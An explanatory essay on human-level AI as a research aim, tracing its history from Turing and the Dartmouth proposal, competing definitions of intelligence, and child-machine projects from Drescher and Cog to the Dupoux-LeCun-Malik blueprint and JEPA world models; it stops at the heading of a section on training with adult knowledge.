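# Human-level AI as the aim of AI research: what it would require and why critics doubt it

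## What "human-level AI" means and how it became an aim

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that matches people across the range of what human minds can do. Most people now call much the same aim artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they define it in conflicting ways. Most AI programs that engineers have built do one job, such as playing chess, filtering spam or reading postcodes off envelopes. A human-level machine would do, or could learn to do, more or less whatever a person can, from following a conversation to picking up a new trade.

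Researchers have pursued human-level AI, on and off, since before the field had a name. They have argued about it throughout, partly because people use the phrase to mean different things. Two people can agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. One may conclude that it has because the program passed a professional exam, while the other thinks it is far off because a child learns to talk without reading vast amounts of text.

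### From Turing to the AI laboratories

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines* that the British mathematician Alan Turing described two ways to build a thinking machine in a 1948 report. One was to replace every part of a man with machinery, using television cameras, microphones, wheels and an "electronic brain", and let the machine roam the countryside to find out about the world for itself. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to build one, but he dropped it as too slow and impracticable. The other was to build a "brain" more or less without a body, which would work on chess, Go and code-breaking.

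Two years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the test now named after him. An interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine by teleprinter and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if it can pass for the human. The teleprinter separates intellectual from physical capacities, so the machine is not penalised for its appearance or lack of physical ability. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. At the end of the paper he hopes that machines will "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and suggests programming something like a child's mind and educating it as a way to get there.

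The field got its name from an August 1955 grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could study the subject for two months the following summer. They based the project on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Their topics included language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity and machines that improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group might make a significant advance on one or more of these in a single summer. They saw the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the speed and memory of the computers of the time.

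That confidence lasted a decade or so. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the four who signed the Dartmouth proposal, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this forecast in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) and remarks that nearly two generations had passed since. Programs that could solve small puzzles became too slow on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to check multiplied with every extra step. Funders lost patience more than once.

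Most researchers turned to narrower problems on which they could show results. Adams, Arel and colleagues argue in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that the field "largely settled" for systems that match or beat people at one specific task. Their main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without being reprogrammed. Another is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but stumbled on a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. Engineers would have had to rewrite much of Watson and have people score new data to move it into insurance or call-centre work. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time they face a new kind of task.

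By the 1990s the original aim had become slightly disreputable. Anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the science journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In the early 2000s Goertzel and a few others wanted a name that would distinguish the old ambition from what AI had come to mean. Shane Legg, who had worked with Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, without much effect. A book and a series of small conferences followed Legg's suggestion. Adams and colleagues based their roadmap on one such meeting, held in Tennessee in 2009. Their goal was a system with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans, and they openly described this as a return to the aim of the 1950s.

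Money moved AGI from the margins to the centre of AI research. Legg co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 to pursue general intelligence, and Google bought it four years later. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and made it the company's mission to ensure that such systems benefit everyone. That is probably the most quoted definition in the industry, but OpenAI has not used it consistently. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on its website, describes systems "generally smarter than humans", a different and much vaguer standard. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, he kept the term AGI but left out the definition. In September, the company suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be about to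 arrive, with a new model.

### Copying the mind, doing the work, learning the work

Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the Dartmouth four, wanted a machine that could show originality. In his part of the proposal, he described two approaches he considered reasonable. Researchers could learn how the brain produces originality and copy the process, or they could choose a class of real problems that require originality and try to write a program that solves them. Rochester expected either approach to succeed eventually, and he had put most of his own effort into the first. He reported that simulating nerve networks had taught researchers something about those networks but had not yet produced any originality.

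Those two approaches have since become two different aims. For some people, a machine reaches human level only if it thinks somewhat as people do, with similar concepts developed in a similar way. This is a natural standard for a cognitive scientist, since such a machine would also be a theory of the human mind. Donald Michie, who worked with Turing on codes during the war and later built early learning machines, distinguished a human-level machine from a human-*type* machine, and wanted both. Proudfoot reports that Michie considered HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001*, human-level but not human-type.

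The usual reply is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks agrees that a machine could reach human-level intelligence by means quite unlike ours, just as a jet flies faster and further than any bird. But he adds that an aeroplane can't take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree. When engineers use a different mechanism, the result tends to be somewhat different, better in some ways and lacking in others, and they can't always tell beforehand what it will lack.

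If mechanism doesn't matter, human-level AI has to be defined by what a machine can do. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of the jobs people hold that machines can perform acceptably. The Foresight Institute quotes the proposal at length in *Robo habilis*. Nilsson took a sample of 22 jobs from an American register, including computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and hotel cleaner. People do all of these jobs, and to colleagues who might protest that nobody will ever automate them all, he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

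Nilsson's employment test and the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter are both based on the work machines can do. Nilsson requires acceptable work, while OpenAI requires highly autonomous machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A machine exactly as competent as an ordinary worker in every trade would score 100 per cent on Nilsson's test but fall short of AGI as the charter defines it. A machine that beat everybody at office work but couldn't do manual work could count as AGI if office work made up most of the economic value. It would still lose marks on Nilsson's test for every job it couldn't do, such as cleaner or roofer's helper.

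So whether a system counts as human-level depends a good deal on whether the definition includes manual skill. Turing deliberately left it out, while Nilsson included it. There is a decent case for including it even if the subject is minds, because much of a hand's skill lies in the brain that controls it. Both employment-based definitions also ignore abilities that nobody pays for. A healthy six-year-old can do none of the 22 jobs and would score about zero, yet Adams and colleagues complained in 2012 that the best AI systems lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old.

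What the six-year-old has is the ability to learn the jobs later. That suggests defining human level by how well a system copes with what it has not met before. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives observations and acts on them. An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with new observations and with a reward, which is just a number. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

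$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

An agent π's score is a weighted sum of its results in every environment μ in E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. Its result in each environment is V, the total reward it can expect to collect there, with rewards capped so that every total is finite. The weight depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and halves with each extra bit. An environment that a 10-bit program can generate therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. Simple environments dominate the sum, but complicated ones still count, and an agent that does well in only one complicated environment scores very low.

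The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has to learn from experience to do well across the whole set. Legg and Hutter had stressed in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that intelligence is the ability to handle a range of situations that one cannot fully anticipate, rather than skill in one fixed and familiar setting. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks their definition among the closest that researchers have come to a consensus. In its pure form, however, the definition can't be used to measure intelligence, because no program can compute K for every environment and there are infinitely many environments to try. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to build a practical version, describes the original as only a theoretical definition. The scale also has no marked human level, because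 nobody knows what a person would score.

Researchers also disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should consider what a system needs to achieve its goals. Legg and Hutter considered the view that intelligence means achieving goals with limited time and resources, and judged the mention of limits "either superfluous, or wrong". François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took nearly the opposite view in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task tells you little on its own, because a developer can raise it as far as he likes by building in knowledge of the task or supplying endless practice. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed, with more credit when the tasks differ from anything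 it has seen. Suppose two programs reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after forty million. On Chollet's definition, the program that needed a thousand games is far more intelligent, provided its advantage didn't come from knowledge its programmers built in.

These standards differ so much that a machine can meet one and fall far short of another. In one of the specimen questions in Turing's 1950 paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player waits about half a minute and gives 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. A pocket calculator gives the correct answer, 105,721, at once. It outperforms everyone alive at arithmetic, but its speed and accuracy would reveal it as a machine in Turing's game. It also doesn't add the way people add, and it will never learn to do anything else. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions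 a second, where a grandmaster considers a handful, but it could not have learned to play draughts. An exact simulation of a newborn's brain, by contrast, would reproduce human cognition and might in time learn as well as any person, but it could not do a job when it was first switched on.

The experts Musser interviewed in September 2026 were divided along these lines. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level as separate dimensions: a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely write a coherent sentence. He thinks AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the AGI movement, points to how much text and computing power today's systems consume and says a truly intelligent machine would read far less than people do and learn better. No test result alone would settle their disagreement,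 because Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth of performance and Bach about efficiency of learning.

### How machines learn

For much of the field's history, programmers wrote by hand the rules that machines followed. In machine learning, they write a program with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers using data or feedback. The program is usually a neural network, which is named after the brain but resembles it only loosely. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the signals from the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless. The training procedure compares the network's output for an example with the output the developers want, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce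 the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next example. After enough rounds, the network gets most examples right, including ones that were not in its training data.

People don't write the rules that such a network learns, and they usually can't work them out from its weights. Turing anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

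The procedure needs something to compare the output with. People can supply it, for example by labelling a million photographs as cat or dog, but this is slow and expensive. Self-supervised learning instead hides part of the data and trains the network to predict it, such as the next word of a sentence or the next frame of a video. Because the hidden part serves as the answer, developers can use as much data as they can collect. A language model is a neural network first trained this way on a large part of everything people have written, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A network can better predict the end of a sentence about a glass falling off a table if its weights capture something about glass, and Agüera y Arcas argues that language models acquire considerable knowledge of the world in this way.

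Reinforcement learning works without a correct answer to copy. The system acts, it receives a reward or doesn't, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely next time. Turing described the same scheme, with punishments as well, and noted its weakness, which is that a teacher who can communicate only this way conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments he gives. A page of text carries far more information than a single reward, which is one reason developers of language models generally train them to predict text first and add rewards later, when the models can already produce something worth rewarding.

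### What turned out to be hard

When Turing asked which intellectual field machines should start with, he noted that many people would choose something very abstract, such as chess. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers had reached adult standards at board games and intelligence-test problems with comparative ease, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is surprising because people find chess much harder than picking up a toy, which any toddler can do.

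His explanation was that animals have been seeing, grasping and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these abilities into large parts of the brain that work without our noticing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently. It feels difficult because we are bad at it, and a machine needs fairly little machinery to do it better. The paradox suggests that, of the jobs on Nilsson's list, machines will manage the proofreader's and the programmer's before the dishwasher's, which is roughly the reverse of what one would expect from their wages. But it only describes the order in which problems have been solved, and sets no limit on what machines can eventually do.

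Some researchers want to start where machines are weakest. They would build a machine with a young child's perception, language and dexterity, and let it learn its way up to adult intelligence. The large laboratories have mostly done the opposite, training systems first on the written knowledge of adults and leaving vision and physical manipulation for later. A number of developmental psychologists, and the AI researchers who follow them, expect both approaches to disappoint if the learner starts with almost no built-in knowledge, because they think learning depends on already knowing something about objects, other agents, number and the like. Certain cognitive scientists deny that machine learning can reproduce human cognition at all, however much data and computing power it has. Other critics object to the aim itself, whether or not it is feasible, because they think a machine that matches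 a human being is the wrong thing to build.

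## The case for building a child-level machine first

Turing arrived at the idea of a child machine by estimating how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. In 1950 he guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do well at the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years could just about finish the job if they discarded nothing, and he wanted a quicker method.

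Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Someone who programs only the state at birth can leave the rest to teachers and the world, instead of having to supply the product of all three. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped there was little enough mechanism to program easily, and he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

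Starting with a child-level machine saves work only if a child's mind is nearly blank. If evolution has already built in most of what an adult mind contains, the child may not be much easier to program than the adult, and psychologists still disagree about how much is built in. Turing also considered giving the machine a complete system of logical inference from the start. If the machine already had the premise that everything its teacher says is true, and the teacher told it to do its homework, it would infer that it should begin.

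Turing didn't expect to design a good child machine on the first try. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to fix it, instead of relying on random mutations.

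In 1948 Turing proposed a robot that would explore the countryside. Proudfoot reports that some of Turing's colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory joked about it living on twigs and scrap iron, and Turing conceded that it would be a serious danger to the ordinary citizen. He gave the plan up, but he thought a machine without a body would have trouble learning languages, because this seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. He considered it the most human of the activities a thinking machine might take up. He was wrong about the need for a body, at least for written language, which language models have since learned without one. By 1950 he was less worried about bodies, because the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.

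Turing also tried to teach a child machine himself. It started with an incomplete program, which it filled in with tentative entries. A "pain" signal cancelled those entries and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He had no suitable computer, so he simulated the machine by following its rules with pencil and paper. It learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and he called the result disappointing. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger got a child machine running on a Cambridge computer. His program simulated a small child on a shopping trip. It learned which shop stocked what, so that next time it could go straight to the right one, but it had no way of moving on from shopping to anything else.

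### Artificial babies

Few people pursued the child-machine idea over the next few decades. Most researchers tried to write down adult knowledge by hand, but they failed to capture common sense. Guerin (2011) explains why in *Learning like a baby*, a survey of attempts to build artificial infants. Hand-written knowledge worked well in narrow domains, but a general-purpose program needs a vast stock of everyday facts, and nobody knew the best form to write them in. If the form is wrong, the facts don't generalise, and engineers have to add a separate fact for every special case. A program that built its own concepts from experience might find forms that its designers had never thought of. Turing had proposed the child machine mainly to save labour, but by this time it was also a way to avoid a problem that nobody knew how to solve with any amount of labour.

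Gary Drescher made an early attempt in a doctoral thesis published in 1991. His simulated baby had a hand, an eye and a mouth, and lived on a seven-by-seven grid. Its knowledge consisted of schemas, an idea Drescher took from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Each schema linked a context, an action and a result. For example, if the hand is in front of the mouth (context) and moves backwards (action), it will touch the mouth (result). A schema began as just an action. The program performed the action many times, recorded what tended to follow, and then added the conditions that made the prediction more reliable.

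The objects that the baby could grab occasionally moved by themselves, so a grab that had just worked might fail the next time. Drescher's program handled this by creating a marker that switched on when grabbing had recently succeeded and off when it stopped succeeding. The marker roughly tracked whether there was something to grab, which no sensor detected. Guerin considers it an approximation to the concept of an object.

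Drescher's program created another schema for every new context or result and had to check all of them at every step. It could not have coped with a much larger world, and Guerin judged that its existing world was too simple for the baby to develop common sense. In 2004, Harold Chaput reproduced Drescher's results with a design that limited the number of schemas and finished learning at one level before moving to the next. He also used the design in a robot that had to find objects and pick them up. The robot discovered that an object slightly off centre drifts sideways as the robot drives forward, and it learned to turn twice before setting off. This is impressive for a machine to learn unaided, but it is far less than a one-year-old knows.

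At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rodney Brooks and a team of students started with a physical robot, Cog. It was humanoid from the waist up, with twenty-one independent directions of movement, cameras, microphones, and sensors for balance and joint position. Proudfoot describes it as a revival of Turing's 1948 plan. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998), Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues based the project on four features of human intelligence that they thought most AI research had neglected: people develop gradually, learn from other people, have bodies, and combine their senses.

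They also argued that each of these makes the engineering easier. Someone putting a jug of milk in the fridge can let the arm swing like a pendulum and just guide the swing. Cog's arms worked the same way. A separate oscillator drove each joint, with no central controller and no model of the arm. When the robot held a Slinky spring between its hands, the pull of the spring brought the two arms into rhythm. When the team took the spring away, the arms lost their coordination.

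Cog's best example of development was learning to point. The robot first learned which eye movement would bring a target to the centre of its view. The team then used that map to teach it to reach towards what it saw, which was much easier than learning to reach from scratch. Cog also learned to locate sounds by matching them with visible movement. A related robot head could find a face, look at it, pick out the eyes, and copy a person who nodded or shook their head.

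In 1998 these skills were still separate components, which the team said it was beginning to put together. Most of the problem was unsolved, because the team hadn't worked out what would let such a robot keep developing, how it could use an old skill in a new setting, or how subsystems with conflicting goals could behave coherently. Learning to point by way of eye movements is one of thousands of steps in a child's development. Writing in 2017, Proudfoot concluded that developmental robotics, the field that grew out of projects like Cog, was still a long way from producing the social intelligence of an infant. She thinks people easily miss this because they respond to robots so warmly. Visitors spoke baby talk to Kismet, a robot face built by Cynthia Breazeal of the Cog team, and apologised for disturbing it.

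### Which child to aim at

Drescher and the Cog team both started from early infancy. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thought this was a mistake. His *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, written in the early 2000s for a proposed research programme of fifteen to twenty years, recommended aiming for a robot with many of the abilities of a child between two and five.

Sloman objected to starting with a newborn because nobody knows what a newborn starts with. Millions of years of evolution may have given it something more specific than general learning mechanisms, though researchers tend to assume that those, plus a few needs and drives, are all it has at birth and that learning explains the rest. Watching babies is a slow way to find out. Sloman proposed working backwards from a five-year-old. If researchers learn what kind of system can do all that a five-year-old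 does, they also learn something about the newborn, because whatever it starts with must be able to grow into such a system.

Adults are a poor target because they have already specialised in one culture, with its language, schooling and skills. A child of four or five can still join almost any culture, so its mind must contain very general learning machinery. Sloman suspected that anyone building an integrated adult mind would have to go through the child stage anyway.

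He set out milestones as short film scripts, including a series about a ladder. In the simplest, a child climbs a ladder to fetch a box from a high shelf and comes down again. Next, the box is too far to one side, so the child climbs down and moves the ladder. Then someone asks the child mid-climb what it is doing. "To get the box" is a good answer, while "to increase my height above the floor" is true but absurd. Later the child has to know that a ladder with its foot right against the wall is unsafe, hold the ladder steady for a friend, and build one from loose rungs and rails. If the rungs don't fit tightly, the child should refuse to climb, explain why, and suggest glue or nails.

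A full project would need hundreds or thousands of such scripts, ordered roughly by difficulty. Sloman insisted that the robot should manage them without anyone programming or training it for each one. That condition matters more now than when he wrote it, because a current language model can answer most of the questions about the ladder without having climbed one. Sloman wanted one system that could both climb the ladder and explain what it was doing.

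Two decades after Cog, Brooks returned to the subject in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, where he picked out four abilities of children, each at a different age.

The earliest of the child-level abilities is a two-year-old's object recognition. The child sees a red ball as red in both sunlight and shade, although the light reaching the eye is different. More importantly, it connects what it sees with what things are for. It can recognise a chair that has the wrong number of legs, is made of an unfamiliar material, or is small enough for a doll, and it can decide that a rock will do to sit on. Brooks once invited a two-year-old on stage during a talk and held up a key she had never seen before. She told him, with some scorn, that it was a key. A child of this age can often learn a new category from one example. After seeing a single drawing of a giraffe, or a stuffed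 one, it will recognise a giraffe in a photograph or at the zoo.

For language, Brooks chose the understanding of a four-year-old. Most four-year-olds can't read, so this goal concerns spoken language. They know when it is their turn to speak and when somebody has interrupted. In a group, they can tell from a glance or a tone of voice that a remark is meant for them, even if nobody says their name. They follow a conversation for many minutes, make sense of half-finished sentences, and cope with background noise and unfamiliar accents. They can discuss things that might have happened but didn't, enjoy nonsense, and tell lies and try to hide it. Brooks was comparing them with the Amazon Echo and Google Home, the talking machines of the time. Language models have since overtaken four-year-olds in grammar and in following a long conversation, but much of his list involves timing, gaze and voice,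 which are not part of the input when a system is trained only on text.

Brooks's third goal is the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. Before touching an unfamiliar object, a six-year-old can judge fairly well whether to use one hand, both hands, or both arms and the chest, and shapes the hand for the grip while still reaching. A child of that age can also tie shoelaces, turn on taps, eat slippery food with chopsticks, cut vegetables, dress themselves and their dolls, pick up a cat without hurting it, and usually wipe their own bottom. When Brooks wrote, he said that no robot could do any of these things in a new place with objects it hadn't seen before. A robot that cares for frail adults would need all these skills, along with the strength to lift and dress them.

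The last goal is the social understanding of an eight-year-old. By that age children can state their own beliefs, wants and intentions, and they know that other people's may differ. Psychologists test this with the false-belief task. A child and another person see a toy elephant in box A. The other person leaves, the experimenter moves the elephant to box B, and the child has to say where the person will look for it after returning. The right answer is box A, because the person still believes the elephant is there. Eight-year-olds also use this understanding constantly outside the laboratory. They can tell what a stranger is trying to do and point out what he is looking for, without anyone explaining the situation.

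Brooks refused to turn these goals into tests because he thought people confuse performance with competence. Performance is success on a particular task, while competence is general ability in the area the task comes from. We can usually infer competence from a person's performance, since people who can name the breed of a dog in a photograph generally know what a dog is, but the inference often fails for machines. Brooks also expected any official test to attract people who would game it, as he thought had happened with the Turing test. His standard was the opinion of generally informed people who had spent a long time with both the system and children of the right age.

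That standard would be hard to game, but it is also hard to apply. Two informed people could spend a month with the same robot and disagree, and a determined sceptic could still say that the machine is merely performing. Sloman's scripts are easier to check, although developers could train for them once they were published. Either approach would be better than a single score. Brooks wrote that even a machine with all four abilities would be only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence.

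### Learning by watching and by doing

Language models learn, but they are not brought up in the way Turing had in mind. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, observe that developers first give a model broad capabilities and then shape its behaviour. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make the most detailed recent proposal for a machine that learns as a child does, which they worked on at Meta. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, they argue that engineers currently do much of the machine's learning for it. Engineers choose the data, decide the order of training and judge when to stop, whereas a child does these things for itself from birth. The proposed machine would have three parts.

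System A learns from observation. It covers what a baby picks up by looking and listening, such as the speech sounds of its native language, and its counterpart in AI is self-supervised learning. Training adjusts the network's weights, w, to make this average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_w(u_i),\, v_i\big)$$

The data consist of N pieces, each perhaps a few seconds of video. A fixed procedure splits piece i into an input u_i, which the system is given, and a target v_i, which it has to predict. The function f is the network, and the loss L measures how far its prediction is from the target.

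This works well with large amounts of data, but people have to choose the data and how to split them. The formula also contains no actions. A system that only watches has trouble telling causes from coincidences, because it can't push one thing to see whether another moves.

System B learns from action, as a baby does when it learns to get about. Children don't begin by copying the way adults walk. They roll, crawl and fall over until something works. The AI counterpart is reinforcement learning, with this objective:

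$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\big]$$

At each moment t, from 0 to T, the world is in some state and the system chooses an action according to its policy π. The world then moves to a new state, and the reward r_t measures how good the action was. The discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

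Trial and error can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it takes an enormous number of trials. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that a realistic body has 200 to 300 independent movements. Even if each of 200 movements could only be on or off, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ combinations to choose from at every instant.

Each system can make up for what the other lacks. System A can compress sensory input into a few useful features and predict the results of actions, so that System B can plan its actions instead of trying them at random. System A's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring. System B can turn the head, pick things up and prod them, which gives System A better data and some evidence about causes.

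Engineers already combine the two kinds of learning, as they do in language models, but they fix the order in advance. Dupoux and colleagues propose leaving this to a controller called System M (for meta-control). It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, pain, or the presence of a face looking straight at the machine, and uses them to decide when to connect and disconnect the senses, the muscles, a memory of past episodes and the two learning systems. It doesn't process images or move limbs itself. Its rules are built in from the start and never change.

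Dupoux and colleagues start from the example of a toddler with a new toy. She may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and daydream about what else the toy could do. Suppose the toy is a box with a lever that makes a duck pop up, and her mind works as they propose. At first System A predicts badly because the box is new. System M registers the large errors and switches System B to exploring, rewarding any action whose result was hard to predict. Under System B's control, she shakes the box, bangs it on the floor and eventually pushes the lever. System M passes the record of each attempt to System A, which learns that the lever brings up the duck. As its predictions improve, the reward for exploring shrinks and she loses interest.

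Then another child makes the duck quack by holding down the lid. System M gives priority to other people, so it stops the exploring and directs her attention to the other child. Copying the action is hard because she sees a hand of a different size from the outside and has to find the commands that would make her own hand do the same. System A works out a likely match and System B tries it, and they may have to alternate several times before the duck quacks. If an adult says "press the lid", System M can immediately mark those words as worth learning from. When she later sits staring into space, System M cuts off the senses and muscles and feeds in memories. System A simulates actions she has never tried, and System B learns from the ones that succeed in the simulation.

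Such a machine is difficult to start up. System A needs the data that good actions provide, System B needs good perception to act well, and System M needs sensible signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues would solve this as nature did, with evolution. A set of numbers φ plays the part of the genes. It determines the initial state of Systems A and B and the fixed rules of System M:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\ B_0{:}B_K)\quad \text{with}\quad A_0, B_0, M = \mathrm{Init}(\phi)$$

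Within one lifetime, A and B change step by step, from A₀ and B₀ to A_K and B_K, as the machine interacts with its environment under the control of M. At the end, a fitness function, written here as a loss, scores the whole lifetime. An outer loop then adjusts φ and starts a new lifetime. People would write only the fitness function and the environments.

The outer loop automates the work of Turing's experimenter, who teaches one child machine after another. It needs an enormous amount of computation, because a whole life supplies only one data point for the outer loop. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points, so a trillion is a low estimate for the total. A million childhoods of two years each would take two million years in real time, so the lives have to run in simulators that are realistic and much faster than the real world.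 Turing had hoped to do better than evolution by having an intelligent person diagnose each failure. An automatic outer loop gives up part of that advantage in exchange for speed.

Nobody has built this machine. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint, and they leave System M's circuits unspecified and report no experiments. Parts of it already exist in programs such as MuZero, which learns an internal model of a game and plans with it. These programs combine prediction and action at a superhuman level, but only within games. A machine that chooses what to learn is also harder to hold to the aims people had in mind for it, and this problem grows the better the design works.

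### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, one of the three, has built a company around part of this plan. He thinks machines need a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including as a result of the system's own actions. He thinks children acquire one largely by watching, long before they can talk. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models instead.

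LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, differs from most video generators, which predict every pixel. Many details of a scene, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter, are unpredictable, and most of them don't matter. JEPA converts its input into a compact set of numbers, then predicts the numbers for the hidden or future part of the scene rather than its pixels. In terms of System A's formula, it replaces the target with an encoded version of the target. An encoder that gave every scene the same numbers would make prediction perfect but useless, so designers have to add something to the training that keeps the numbers for different scenes distinct.

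Once the model can take actions into account, the system can plan by simulating possible series of actions and picking the one that should end closest to its goal. Dupoux and colleagues write that JEPA models trained on video capture physics better than pixel-based models and adapt quickly to robots. LeCun co-wrote that paper, so its assessment is not independent.

Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had $1.03 billion in funding by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article describes late-May preprints from LeCun's circle that supported the kind of target JEPA predicts but also found that current models remain brittle. Outsiders can't easily tell how much further the company has got. World-model companies, including AMI Labs, disclose little about their progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026),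 a summary of a September TechCrunch article. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is very little evidence of whether a machine can learn what a toddler knows.

### From child to adult

The weakest step in the case is the one from a child-level machine to an adult-level one. Nobody has shown how a machine with a young child's abilities would develop an adult's.

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) argue that the developmental approach has more potential than its rivals, but concede that it has not scaled to adult competence. They identify two places where it gets stuck. The Speaking Gap comes at about the age of two, just before children talk fluently, and developmental projects had not fully reached even that point. The Reading Gap comes later, when a person starts to learn from written sources and to judge which of them to trust. Adults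 get most of their knowledge from other people, so a machine that could not cross this gap would have to rediscover that knowledge for itself.

Stefik and Price think that the path to human-level AI starts with a machine that learns as a young child does. Children play, tease, hear jokes and discover that people sometimes say things that aren't true, and from this they learn to ask who is telling them something and why. This is a plausible account of children, but it is untested as an engineering plan because no machine has got far enough to try it.

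A machine that matches an eight-year-old's abilities may lack whatever lets a child keep developing. Human brains go on changing for twenty years in ways that nobody fully understands, so the fact that children become adults doesn't show that a child-level machine could reach adult level. Brooks's four goals describe what children can do at a certain age but not how they go on to learn more, so a machine could meet them all and never advance further. Turing hoped for a snowball effect, in which everything the machine learned would make the next thing easier to learn. Cog's step from looking to pointing is a small example of this, but Cog went no further.

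A machine that learns at a child's rate would therefore be more convincing evidence. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many attempts people and machines need to master an unfamiliar video game, or how many hours of speech they need to hear to learn a language. A machine that started with a two-year-old's skills and learned as fast as a real child for a year would be a better sign than one that had an eight-year-old's skills but had stopped learning.

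None of them expects this soon. Dupoux and colleagues think that machines able to learn a broad range of things by themselves are probably decades away. Sloman said he wasn't promising a convincing copy of a child within a few decades. He regarded the project mainly as science, a way to find out what young minds are and how they work. On that view, an artificial child that never developed into an adult would still be worth building, because researchers could examine it to find out what was missing.

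## The case for training on adult knowledge first

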